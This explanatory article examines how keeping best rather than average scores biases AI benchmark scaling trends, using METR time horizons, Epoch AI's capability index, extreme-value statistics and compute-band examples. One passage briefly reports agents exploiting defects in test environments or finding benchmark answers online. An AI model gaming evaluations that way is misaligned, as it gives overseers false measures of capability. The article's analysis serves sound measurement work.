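# Best scores versus average scores in AI benchmark trends, and how selecting the best runs biases the slope

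## What do benchmark scaling plots summarise, and which scores do they keep?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A benchmark scaling plot shows the scores of many systems, one point per model, against a quantity that grows as the field advances. This quantity may be training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP), the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), or the release date. The analyst then fits a line or curve to the points, reads a rate of progress from its slope, and often extends the fit into the future.

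The best-known plot of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), GPT-3.5 could complete programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, GPT-4 could complete tasks that take 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take an estimated 12 hours in February 2026. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means exponential growth.

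Each point on the plot summarises one model's scores, and the fitted line summarises those points. The slope of the line depends partly on which scores the analyst kept.

### Definitions on a small set of scores

Suppose five models used about the same training compute and came out within one year, and an evaluator ran the same test three times on each model. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Released | Scores of the three runs | Mean of runs | Best of runs | Running maximum of the means |
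|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | 48, 50, 52 | 50 | 52 | 50 |
| B | March | 41, 44, 47 | 44 | 47 | 50 |
| C | May | 55, 58, 61 | 58 | 61 | 58 |
| D | August | 50, 55, 60 | 55 | 60 | 58 |
| E | October | 60, 63, 66 | 63 | 66 | 63 |

A run is one complete evaluation of one model on the benchmark. Runs of the same model differ because language models generate text partly at random. For three runs, the mean averages all three scores, while the best of runs keeps only the highest.

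The five models fall in one band, a range of compute within which an analyst groups models. If each model's score is the mean of its runs, the band's mean is 54 and its median, the middle score, is 55. A quantile is the score at or below which a stated share of the models fall. Four of the five models score 58 or less, so 58 serves as the 0.8 quantile. A conditional quantile is the same quantity at a given level of compute. A top-k summary averages the k highest scores, which gives 60.5 for k = 2 and the maximum, 63, for k = 1.

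The running maximum instead orders models by release date and gives the highest score that any model has reached so far. Models A, C and E set records because each scored higher than every earlier release. The scores of B and D don't affect the running maximum.

Suppose model C's developer trained three variants, which are separately trained or tuned versions that could have been released under the same name. With different tuning, they scored 50, 54 and 58, and the developer released the one that scored 58. The 58 in the table is then a maximum too, although nobody outside the company can see that. An analyst could represent this one band by 54, by 66, or by several numbers in between without making an arithmetic error.

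### Two measures built from many scores

Single benchmarks soon become too easy to separate the leading models, so long-run trends tend to rest on composite measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, places models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

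C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145.4, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on the one with a slope of 0.08 and 72% on the one with a slope of 0.21. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first fitted this equation by least squares to 1,324 scores of 179 models. Epoch AI now estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by Bayesian methods, which yield a range of plausible values for each model, and reports the mean. The fit does not use release dates or compute figures. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at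 least four of the model's scores, after rescaling, lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

METR's time horizon rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the working time of a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, timed professionals on most of them, and estimated the rest. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. For each model the researchers then fitted

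probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The fitted h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon at 80% follows from the same curve as h × (1/4)^(1/β), and it is much shorter: 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 59 minutes at 50%. A straight-line regression of log h on release date gives the doubling time.

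METR has since added far longer and more open-ended tasks to the suite in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Time horizons also need some care as a unit of measurement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated horizons for 26 models and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

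### Four places where scores drop out

Selection can begin among the runs and settings of a single model. When a model has scores at several settings, such as different amounts of thinking effort or different hosting companies, the ECI fit uses the highest score on each benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. This rule aims to capture the upper end of what the model can do, and it merges only models with the same name and release day. METR counts every run. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it chooses the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, using a small separate set of tasks, so a lucky result there does not enter the published score. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which covers training models by rewarding successful answers, also uses averages. It fits its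 compute curves to average pass rates, with 16 answers to each of 1,000 held-out prompts.

Selection also happens inside the developer's own organisation, where the developer builds several variants and releases one under the public name. Outsiders rarely see the rejected variants. Open models give a rough idea of how much variants can differ, because anyone can tune them and post the result. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gathers about 5,000 existing evaluations of open models and adds over 2,000 new ones. Many of the models descend from the same base model and therefore share one compute figure, yet scores vary substantially even at similar compute.

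Analysts discard more scores when they group models into bands and keep only the upper part of each. Zhang and colleagues estimate the 0.98 conditional quantile rather than the maximum, which they rejected because every model family had outliers.

The last selection step depends on release date. In an analysis of the index's frontier, Epoch AI fits its lines only to models that set a record on release. These include 13 reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and 10 others, while the index now covers 264 models. Small score differences can decide which models are included. In early 2024, GPT-4 held the record at 126.19. The fit excludes GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 125.98 in January, but includes Claude 3 Opus, which scored 126.51 in February. The 90% interval around each of the three scores is more than six points wide, so the scores are weak evidence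 of which model was the most capable.

These cuts are independent, so a plot may average at one level and take the maximum at the next. The ECI frontier takes the highest score across settings, then keeps only the releases that set a record. METR averages over runs, but when it enlarged its task suite it re-estimated only 14 of 33 earlier models, in part because some of the others had been far from the frontier and were unlikely to change the trend (METR, 2026). Describing a plot as showing "best" or "average" scores is therefore incomplete without saying at which level.

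### Three questions that a trend can answer

The typical score at a given level of compute is the mean or median over the models in a compute band, with each model represented by the mean of its runs. In the invented data that is 54 or 55. Selection still affects this average, because it covers only the models that reached the database. Epoch AI staff have acknowledged that they test frontier models first and that coverage of smaller ones is spottier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes that the Notable Models database, which many compute trends draw on, admits models for state-of-the-art results as well as for heavy citation, high training cost or wide use. The average of such a collection is higher than the average of all models.

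A team planning a training run instead wants to know what competent people can reliably achieve with a given budget. A high conditional quantile is the natural summary for this purpose, and Zhang and colleagues intend theirs to be used this way. At 10^24 FLOP, they estimate an attainable accuracy of 0.83 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 0.54 on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. However, a 0.98 quantile is a level that about 98 of every 100 models in the collection did not exceed. Whether a competent team can reliably reach it depends on how many of those models came from competent teams and how many attempts the team can make.

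Estimating what the best existing system can do calls for a maximum over models, but not over runs. The best system in the table is E. Its luckiest run scored 66, but the fair estimate of its ability is its mean over runs, 63.

### The case for following the frontier

Many published trends follow the top scores for good reasons. Kwa and colleagues motivate their measure by the risk that a sufficiently capable system could help develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or copy itself beyond human control. They also note that many developers have committed to safeguards that depend on measured capability. A single system is enough to create dangers like these, even if the average model on the market is less capable.

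Averages also change with business decisions that don't affect the state of the art. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 together with two smaller and cheaper versions, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. Epoch AI puts them at 150, 145.9 and 141.1 on the ECI. Their average is 145.7, more than four points below GPT-5 alone. If developers release more small models each year, the average over all releases can stagnate even while models of every size improve.

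The other argument for keeping the best score is that faulty measurement can hide what a model can do. Epoch AI's review of how evaluators run benchmarks reports that changing the scaffold alone shifts results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Some hosting companies return empty or truncated answers, which then count as failures. Because such faults lower scores, the highest of several may well be the most accurate. For the same reason, Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, but the leading commercial products to assess frontier capability.

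This last argument holds only for errors that lower scores, and some errors raise them. The same review describes agents that exploit a defect in the test environment or find the original dataset on the open web, and taking the maximum selects those results. Chance can also raise or lower a score. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings with the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a science test of 198 questions, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, so there is little reason to prefer the 80%.

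### From the best model to a rate of progress

Even a correct figure for today's best model does not supply a rate. A rate compares two dates, and the best score at each date is the typical score plus a gap between the typical model and the winner. Hence

change in best score = change in typical score + change in the gap.

If the gap between the best and typical scores stays constant, both trend lines have the same slope. But the gap tends to widen when more models compete, as the next section explains. Suppose typical scores rise from 50 to 54 in a year, while the number of models tested grows from 3 to 30 and the gap grows from 4 to 10. The best score then rises from 54 to 64. If the top models really are that good, both best scores are accurate and the frontier did advance by 10 points. But 6 of those points came with a tenfold increase in the number of models tested, and a forecast of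 another 10 assumes the gap will widen again. If the models tested each year are equally able and the gap comes only from lucky runs, the best model improved by only 4 points. The bias can also flatten the line, as when an evaluator who has reported the best run for years starts averaging over runs, which narrows the gap.

The choice of which models to include can also change the measured rate of progress, even when the scores of public models stay the same. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic found that the company's models had recently improved at 1.9 times their earlier pace, compared with 1.7 times in Anthropic's own document for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

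Conversely, a trend's slope can be right even if the heights of its points are wrong. Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in their trend than in the horizon of any particular model, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all models together. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human task times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis could not test for the possibility that stronger professionals may have timed the harder tasks, a bias that would grow with task length and so could change the doubling time.

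## Why is the best of several scores higher than the typical one, and by how much?

Suppose two models are equally able, and a benchmark is equally likely to score each of them 5 points too high or 5 points too low. If the errors are independent, the higher of the two scores is 5 points too high in three of the four equally likely outcomes and 5 points too low in the fourth, an average error of +2.5 points. Each model's own score is right on average, and the error arises because the analyst picks the higher score after seeing both. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a version of this example from a 2006 article by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

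### The distribution of a maximum

Let F(x) be the probability that a single score is x or lower. The highest of n scores is x or lower only if every one of them is. When the scores are independent and come from the same distribution, the probabilities multiply:

P(highest score ≤ x) = F(x)^n.

*Extremes and Records* (Sabhapandit, 2019) derives the theory of maxima from this formula. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a single score has an 84% chance of falling below the point one standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) above the mean. The chance that ten scores all fall below that point is 0.84^10, or about 18%. The best of ten therefore lands above it about 82% of the time, compared with 16% for a single score.

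Differentiating F(x)^n gives the density of the maximum, n × F(x)^(n−1) × f(x), where f is the density of a single score. The average of x over this density is the expected best score. For normal scores it takes a simple form:

E[highest score] = mean + c(n) × SD.

Here c(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and SD 1. Exact expressions are known for small n, such as c(2) = 1/√π, but apparently not for general n (Michelen 2019, *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls in a Bin*). The values below therefore come from numerical integration.

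| Number of scores, n | c(n) | SD of the maximum | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 2.15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.53 | 2.45 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.46 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 3.03 |

For other values of n, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives c(n) ≈ (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)^4, fitted for n from 2 to 100 million.

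The excess grows quickly at first and then very slowly. Going from one score to ten adds 1.54 SDs, and going from ten to a hundred adds only another 0.97. For very large n, c(n) approaches √(2 ln n), but the last column of the table shows how far this rule overshoots at realistic values of n. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, gives the next term of the expansion, −(ln ln n + ln 4π − 2γ) / √(8 ln n), where γ is about 0.577. This term lowers the estimate for a hundred scores from 3.03 to 2.56, close to the true 2.51.

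The third column shows that the best of many scores varies less than a single score does, so a series of best scores can look reassuringly steady. Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, gives an extreme example in which an analyst picks the highest of 2,981 independent estimates of a quantity whose true value is 0. Each estimate is right on average and has an SD of 0.100. The selected estimate averages 0.354 with an SD of only 0.033, so analysts who repeated the whole search on new data would agree closely on a wrong answer. The mean of several scores varies even less than the maximum (for ten scores, the SDs are 0.32 and 0.59) and is not shifted upward.

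Because c(n) multiplies the SD, a method with widely scattered results gains more from extra attempts than a consistent one. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with two text classifiers, each trained 50 times with random settings. Logistic regression, the simpler method, had the higher expected best score with fewer than ten attempts, but a neural network overtook it with more.

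An analyst who has all the runs can estimate the expected best of a smaller number, without assuming a normal distribution, by averaging the maximum over all subsets of that size. Model D in the invented data scored 50, 55 and 60 in its three runs. The three possible pairs have maxima of 55, 60 and 60, so the estimate for the best of two runs is 58.3. This method is unbiased. Allowing the same run to appear twice in a pair lowers the estimate to 57.2, which is slightly too low on average. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) still recommends the version with repeats, because its estimates varied less in simulations and were closer to the true value overall.

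### Ten equally able models

Luck alone can produce a convincing leader. Suppose ten models would each answer 70% of all questions of a certain kind correctly, and a benchmark contains 200 such questions. The standard error, which is the SD of a score around the model's true ability, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points.

The expected best score is therefore 70 + 1.54 × 3.2, or about 75%. The leader appears to be 5 points better than the average model, although all ten have the same ability. With a hundred such models, the expected best score is about 78%.

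Adding questions reduces the excess slowly, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions. A benchmark of 800 questions would halve the excess to 2.5 points. Adding models increases it, although going from ten to a hundred multiplies it by only 1.6.

### Heavy tails and score ceilings

How fast the maximum grows with the number of draws depends on the distribution's upper tail, the part far above the mean. An exponential distribution has a thicker upper tail than a normal one, and the best of n draws from it exceeds the mean by 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n SDs on average, which is 1.93 SDs for ten draws and 4.19 for a hundred. Power-law tails are even thicker. If the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^(−α), the typical maximum grows in proportion to n^(1/α), as Sabhapandit shows. With α = 3, taking ten times as many draws multiplies the typical maximum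 by 2.15.

Heavy tails are a practical concern for measures without an upper limit, such as METR's time horizon. Suppose the logarithms of the horizons are normally distributed and one SD corresponds to a factor of two. The best of ten models then typically has a horizon 2.9 times that of the middle model, and the best of a hundred 5.7 times. These gaps are the usual 1.54 and 2.51 SDs on a logarithmic axis, but they look much larger in hours.

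Accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If every score between 0 and 100 were equally likely, the expected best of n models would be 100 × n/(n + 1), which is 90.9 for ten models and 99.0 for a hundred. Noise also shrinks near the ceiling. On 200 questions, the standard error is 3.2 points for a model at 70% but 1.2 points for a model at 97%. The best of ten equally accurate models would therefore beat their true accuracy by an average of 5 points at 70%, but by less than 2 at 97%. As scores approach 100%, luck adds less to the top score, which also flattens a line through the best scores.

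### Averaging the top few scores

Averaging the top k scores instead of taking the maximum reduces the excess but does not remove it. Among ten draws from a normal distribution, the three highest lie on average 1.54, 1.00 and 0.66 standard deviations above the mean. Their average is 1.07, so a top-3 average still has more than two thirds of the maximum's excess over the mean.

The top-3 average also remains sensitive to the number of models. The top three of 30 draws average 1.67 SDs above the mean. Going from 10 to 30 models raises the top-3 average by 0.61 SDs, compared with 0.50 for the maximum. This is because selection with a fixed k becomes stricter as the field grows. Three models are the top 30% of a field of 10, but the top 10% of a field of 30.

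Keeping a fixed share of the models gives a result that depends less on how many there are. The top tenth averages 1.54 SDs above the mean with ten models, 1.67 with 30, and about 1.75 with a very large number. A conditional quantile is similarly stable, at least once a band has enough models to estimate it. This stability matters for the slope whenever some compute bands contain more models than others.

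### Separating luck from real differences

Real models differ in ability, so the best score is high partly because the best model is good. A model's observed score is X = T + e, where T is its true ability and e is the measurement error. If abilities have mean μ and SD τ, and errors are independent of ability with mean 0 and SD s, the variances add and the observed scores have an SD of √(τ² + s²).

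With τ = 4 points and s = 3 points, the observed SD is 5 points. The expected best of ten models is 1.54 × 5 = 7.7 points above the mean. To find how much of this is luck, note that the covariance between e and X is s², because e is one part of X and is independent of the other. Dividing by the variance of X gives the slope of a regression of error on score. For normal distributions this regression is exact:

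E[e given X] = s² / (τ² + s²) × (X − μ).

The ranking uses only the observed scores, so the formula also applies to the winner. Luck accounts for 9/25, or 36%, of the winner's lead over the average, so its expected error is 2.8 points. The remaining 4.9 points of the lead are real.

Subtracting the expected error from the score gives the shrinkage formula, which pulls a score back towards the mean of its group:

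estimated ability = μ + τ² / (τ² + s²) × (X − μ).

If the ten models average 70% and the leader scores 77.7%, the estimate of the leader's ability is 70 + 0.64 × 7.7, or about 74.9%. A noisier test lowers the multiplier and therefore the estimate.

The most able of the ten models has an expected ability 1.54 × 4 = 6.2 points above the mean. The highest-scoring model's expected ability is only 4.9 points above the mean, because the most able model doesn't always get the highest score. The top score therefore overstates the ability of the model that earned it by 2.8 points on average, and the true frontier, the ability of the most able model, by 1.5. The 1.5-point error applies to an analyst who wants to know how good the best existing model is.

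A short proof in Ben-Haim shows that neither error depends on the normal distribution. It assumes only that each model's score, before selection, equals its ability on average. The winning score is at least as high as the truly best model's score, since otherwise that model would have won. The expected winning score is therefore at least as high as the truly best model's ability, which is at least as high as the winner's.

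A winning score tends to overstate how good the winner is, an effect called the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Smith and Winkler named the same effect the optimizer's curse for decisions where someone picks the option with the highest estimated value.

The effect is weaker when the competitors' true values are further apart. In Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, three options have equally spaced true values, and each estimate has an error with an SD of 1. When the true values are identical, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. It is still 0.54 too high with a spacing of 1, and 0.21 too high with a spacing of 2, even though the best option then wins 92% of the time. The original article gave 0.22 and 0.05 for those two spacings because of an error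 in the simulation. Clear gaps between models therefore reduce the bias less than readers of that article may have concluded.

The size of the curse varies widely on real leaderboards. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for 14 benchmarks by repeatedly resampling the tasks and re-ranking the models. By this estimate, the leader's score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and by more than 1 point on seven of the benchmarks. The paper also reports a more direct check that requires hardly any theory, which ranked the models on one half of the tasks and scored them again on the other half. The gap between the leader's two scores averaged 2.38 points. This figure exaggerates the curse on the full leaderboards, because half a benchmark is noisier than a whole one.

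Shrinkage needs a value for τ, which nobody observes. An analyst can estimate it by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the observed scores (25 − 9 = 16 in the example), but the estimate is rough with only ten models. Ben-Haim objects more broadly that the method assumes known distributions, and asks where they would come from. The choice of group also matters, because shrinking a new model's score towards the average of models from two years earlier would treat progress as luck. An analyst of trends would have to shrink it towards the score expected at that date or compute.

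Shrinkage also preserves the effect of having more models. With a hundred models instead of ten, the expected ability of the most able one rises from 6.2 to 10 points above the mean. This gain in ability is real, so a correction for noise should not remove it.

### Records without progress

A running maximum can never fall, so luck that enters it stays until a later model beats it. Suppose models arrive one after another and their scores all come from the same unchanging distribution. Each of the first n models is equally likely to have the highest score so far, so the chance that the nth model sets a record is 1/n. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records:

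1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n.

The expected number of record scores among n models is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, counting the first model as a record. This sum is 2.9 for ten models and 5.2 for a hundred. Sabhapandit shows that this holds for every continuous distribution, and that the variance of the number of records is the sum minus (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²), which gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for a hundred models. Benchmark scores come in steps, so models can tie, which makes strict records slightly rarer.

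The heights of the records do depend on the distribution of scores. For the equally able models on the 200-question test, the expected best score so far starts at 70%, then reaches 75% after ten releases and 78% after a hundred. A plot would show several new "state-of-the-art" results and a rising frontier, although no model was better than any other.

However, a climb due to luck alone slows down if models arrive at a steady pace. Out of a hundred releases, the last fifty have only a one-half chance of including a new record. Real progress keeps producing records, so counting them is a simple test. If the distribution of scores never changed, the 264 models in Epoch AI's index would include about 6 records, and ten times as many models would include only 8 or 9. Luck therefore cannot explain the 23 record-setters in the index's frontier fit.

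That test supports the existence of progress but doesn't establish the size of each step. On the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, the top score rose 13 times in 2025. Xu and colleagues report a median rise of 0.8 points and estimate that the current leaders' scores of 79.2% are 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The estimate applies to one snapshot of the leaderboard, so it cannot show which of the seven were lucky, but none of them would be convincing evidence of a better model on its own. The total rise over the year is much harder to attribute to luck.

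### Correlated models count for less

All these figures assume independent scores. If the two models in the opening example always had the same error, both would score too high or both too low, and the higher of their scores would be right on average.

Partial correlation lies in between. Suppose every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ. Each score then behaves like the sum of a component common to all the models, with a share ρ of the variance, and an individual component with the remaining 1 − ρ. The common component moves all scores together and cannot help one model to win. Only the individual components compete, and the expected excess becomes

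c(n) × √(1 − ρ) × SD.

At ρ = 0.5, the best of a hundred models' scores exceeds the mean by 1.77 SDs, about as much as the best of 16 independent scores. At ρ = 0.9, the excess is 0.79 SDs, less than for the best of three independent scores. Negative correlation makes the excess larger, but for normal scores it can never exceed √(2 ln n) SDs, whatever the correlations.

The effective n only restates correlated scores as an equivalent number of independent ones, and that number depends on the quantity of interest. Geneticists, who test many correlated gene variants at once, have formulas for an effective number of tests. *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled by methods based on the effective number of independent tests?* (2016) applies three of them to 1,000 tests with a correlation of 0.1 and gets values between 901 and 995. For the expected maximum of the same 1,000 tests,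 the equivalent number is only about 570.

Correlations between AI models also vary widely. Fifty tuned versions of one open base model have similar abilities, so they add less to the real spread than 50 independently trained models. A family of almost identical versions would count as roughly one draw. Biau argues more generally that the effective size of a search depends on how many candidates are statistically distinguishable, rather than on the total number.

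Measurement errors are correlated too, because all models usually answer the same questions. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually easy questions, every score rises. In the example of ten equally able models, an error correlation of 0.5 would lower the expected best score from 75% to 73.5%.

On SWE-bench Verified, a score of 79.2% on the 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points. If all 173 models on the leaderboard were equally able and had independent errors, the leader's expected excess would be 4.9 points. But Xu and colleagues place only 13 models in the leading tier, the group whose order cannot be determined from the data, and for 13 models the formula gives 3.0 points. Their own estimate is only 0.9 points, because resampling whole tasks preserves the correlation between models and because the 13 probably differ somewhat in ability. Using all 173 models in c(n) would therefore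 overstate the leader's luck about fivefold.

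## How does keeping the top scores in each compute or token band change the slope?

Keeping the top score in each compute band distorts the slope only if the gap between the best and mean scores changes with compute. If the gap is constant, a line through the best scores is parallel to a line through the means.

### The condition for a biased slope

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so that one unit is a tenfold increase, and let the mean score in a band be a + b × x. If a band has n models whose scores have an SD of s, the expected best score is

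a + b × x + c(n) × s,

where c(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws (1.16 for 5 models, 2.51 for 100). The last term is the excess, and both n and s can differ between bands. A least-squares line through the best scores has an expected slope of

b + Σ (x − x̄) × excess / Σ (x − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average of x over the bands. The second term is the bias. It is zero if the excess is the same in every band, positive if the excess tends to grow with compute, and negative if it tends to shrink. With three bands one unit apart, the bias is half the difference between the excess in the last band and in the first. The same algebra applies if x measures training tokens or inference tokens.

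Between 5 and 100 models, c(n) rises by about 1 for every tenfold increase in n. So if the number of models per band doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, the slope is too steep by about 0.3 SD per tenfold increase.

Differences in spread between bands can change the slope even when every band has the same number of models. With 20 models in each of three bands and SDs of 4, 6 and 8 points, the gap between the top score and the average grows from 7.5 to 14.9 points, which adds 3.7 points per tenfold increase in compute to the slope. This extra slope reflects faster improvement among the best models if the spread comes from real differences in ability, but not if it comes from measurement noise.

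The spread of scores also depends on how close they are to 0% or 100%. Suppose ability within each band follows a normal distribution with an SD of 0.5 on the logit scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is accuracy. If the middle model scores 50%, 82% and 95% in three successive bands, the best of 20 typically scores 72%, 92% and 98%. The middle model gains 45 points and the best model only 26, because the best model has less room to improve. Near the bottom of the scale, the best model gains more than the middle one. If the middle model scores 2%, 12% and 50%, the best of 20 typically scores about 5%, 26% and 72%, a gain of 67 points compared with 48. Plotting logits instead of percentages gives both lines the same slope in each example.

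### One return to compute, two opposite slopes

In the next example, the true mean rises by 5 points per tenfold increase in compute and the SD is 6 points in every band. Only the number of models changes.

| Training compute | True mean | Expected best with 5, 20 and 100 models | Expected best with 20 models in each band | Expected best with 100, 20 and 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 50 | 57.0 | 61.2 | 65.0 |
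| 10^23 FLOP | 55 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 60 | 75.0 | 71.2 | 67.0 |
| Slope per tenfold compute | 5.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

A developer who trains one model with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^22 should expect to gain 10 points, whether there are more large models or more small ones. But the best scores rise by 18 points when there are more large models, which makes compute appear almost twice as valuable as it is. They rise by only 2 points when there are more small models, so compute hardly seems to matter.

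An analyst could not spot the problem from the plot, since the best scores from the three bands lie almost on a straight line in both cases. Having ten times as many models in every band (50, 200 and 1,000) lowers the slope only from 9.0 to 8.0. Averaging the top three scores in each band makes the problem worse, with slopes of 9.9 and 0.1, because three models are a smaller fraction of a larger band.

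### Which case fits real data

Small models are cheaper to tune, so public leaderboards contain far more of them. Zhang and colleagues list how many models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, descend from each widely used base model. The listed base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (7B to 9B) have about 1,650 descendants, including 633 from Llama 3 8B. Those from 13B to 32B have about 370, and those from 70B to 72B have about 100. The imbalance is similar among the models that Zhang and colleagues evaluated themselves, where only 97 of the 1,222 models from named families descend from a base model larger than 13B.

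From 7B upwards, the data resemble the last column of the table, and a line through the best scores understates how much scores rise with compute. If the scores were independent with a standard deviation of 6 points, the best of 1,650 would be about 20 points above the mean and the best of 100 about 15. A 70B model takes about ten times as much compute as a 7B model trained on the same number of tokens, so the uneven counts could hide a real gain of 5 points per tenfold increase in compute. The actual distortion is probably smaller, because many of the 1,650 models are closely related.

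Below 7B, the bias has the opposite sign. Base models of up to 4B have fewer than half as many descendants as the 7B to 9B group, so the best scores rise too steeply up to that group and too slowly after it. A reader could mistake this bend for diminishing returns to scale.

The counts also change over time. The listed 70B to 72B base models had 52 descendants up to June 2024 but 10 in the first quarter of 2025, while the 7B to 9B group went from 346 to 533. With an SD of 6 points, the understatement of the slope would grow from about 4 to about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. Extra compute would seem to become much less useful within a year, even if models of each size scored exactly as before. The number of large models probably fell less steeply than in these counts, since the list omits base models with fewer than ten descendants in a period.

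Outliers and these uneven counts are two reasons Zhang and colleagues prefer a high conditional quantile to band maxima. They argue that a regression on maxima would mix real gains with the effects of how many models people trained, how hard they searched for good settings, and how many weak runs they discarded.

### One outlier can reverse the trend

A model called Benchmaxx, based on Llama 3.2 1B, scored 0.83 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The next best model with that base scored 0.36. Benchmaxx's score is also higher than the 0.70 that Zhang and colleagues estimate is attainable with 10^24 FLOP. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the two best scores for the same base were 0.48 and 0.08. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they point out that several independent models usually reproduce a broadly useful improvement, whereas an isolated high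 score can come from overfitting to the benchmark or from leaked answers.

Suppose Benchmaxx falls in the lowest of three equally spaced bands and the next best score there is 0.36. Benchmaxx then raises the band's maximum by 47 points and lowers the slope by 23.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, enough to reverse almost any plausible trend. An equally large outlier in the highest band would raise the slope by the same amount, and one in the middle band would leave it unchanged. Averaging the top three scores in each band reduces the effect, but Benchmaxx still lowers the slope by at least 7.8 points.

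Crowded bands are more likely to contain a model that trained on the test answers. If 1 in 100 models had done so, the chance of having at least one would be 5% in a band of five models, 18% in a band of 20 and 63% in a band of 100. In data with many small models, contamination therefore tends to flatten the line further. A high quantile protects against a single outlier only if the band is large enough. The 0.98 quantile of a band with fewer than 50 models is its maximum.

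### Moving the band edges

The slope can also change with where the analyst sets the edges of the bands. Take six models with log compute of 22.2, 22.8, 23.1, 23.6, 24.2 and 24.8, and scores of 50, 53, 62, 55, 60 and 66. With edges at 23 and 24, the band maxima are 53, 62 and 66, a rise of 6.5 points per band. Moving the first edge to 23.2 puts the model that scored 62 into the lowest band. The maxima become 62, 55 and 66, and the rise drops to 2 points per band.

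The same change affects the means less, reducing their rise from 5.75 to 4 points per band. A line fitted directly to all six models needs no band edges and rises by 5.2 points per tenfold increase in compute.

The width of the bands can also affect the slope. If scores rise with compute, the best model in a wide band tends to come from the band's upper end, but it is usually plotted at the centre. This doesn't change the slope when all bands have the same width and models fill them evenly. However, the largest models often reach only partway into the last band, so its best score comes from a lower position within the band than in the others, which flattens the end of the line.

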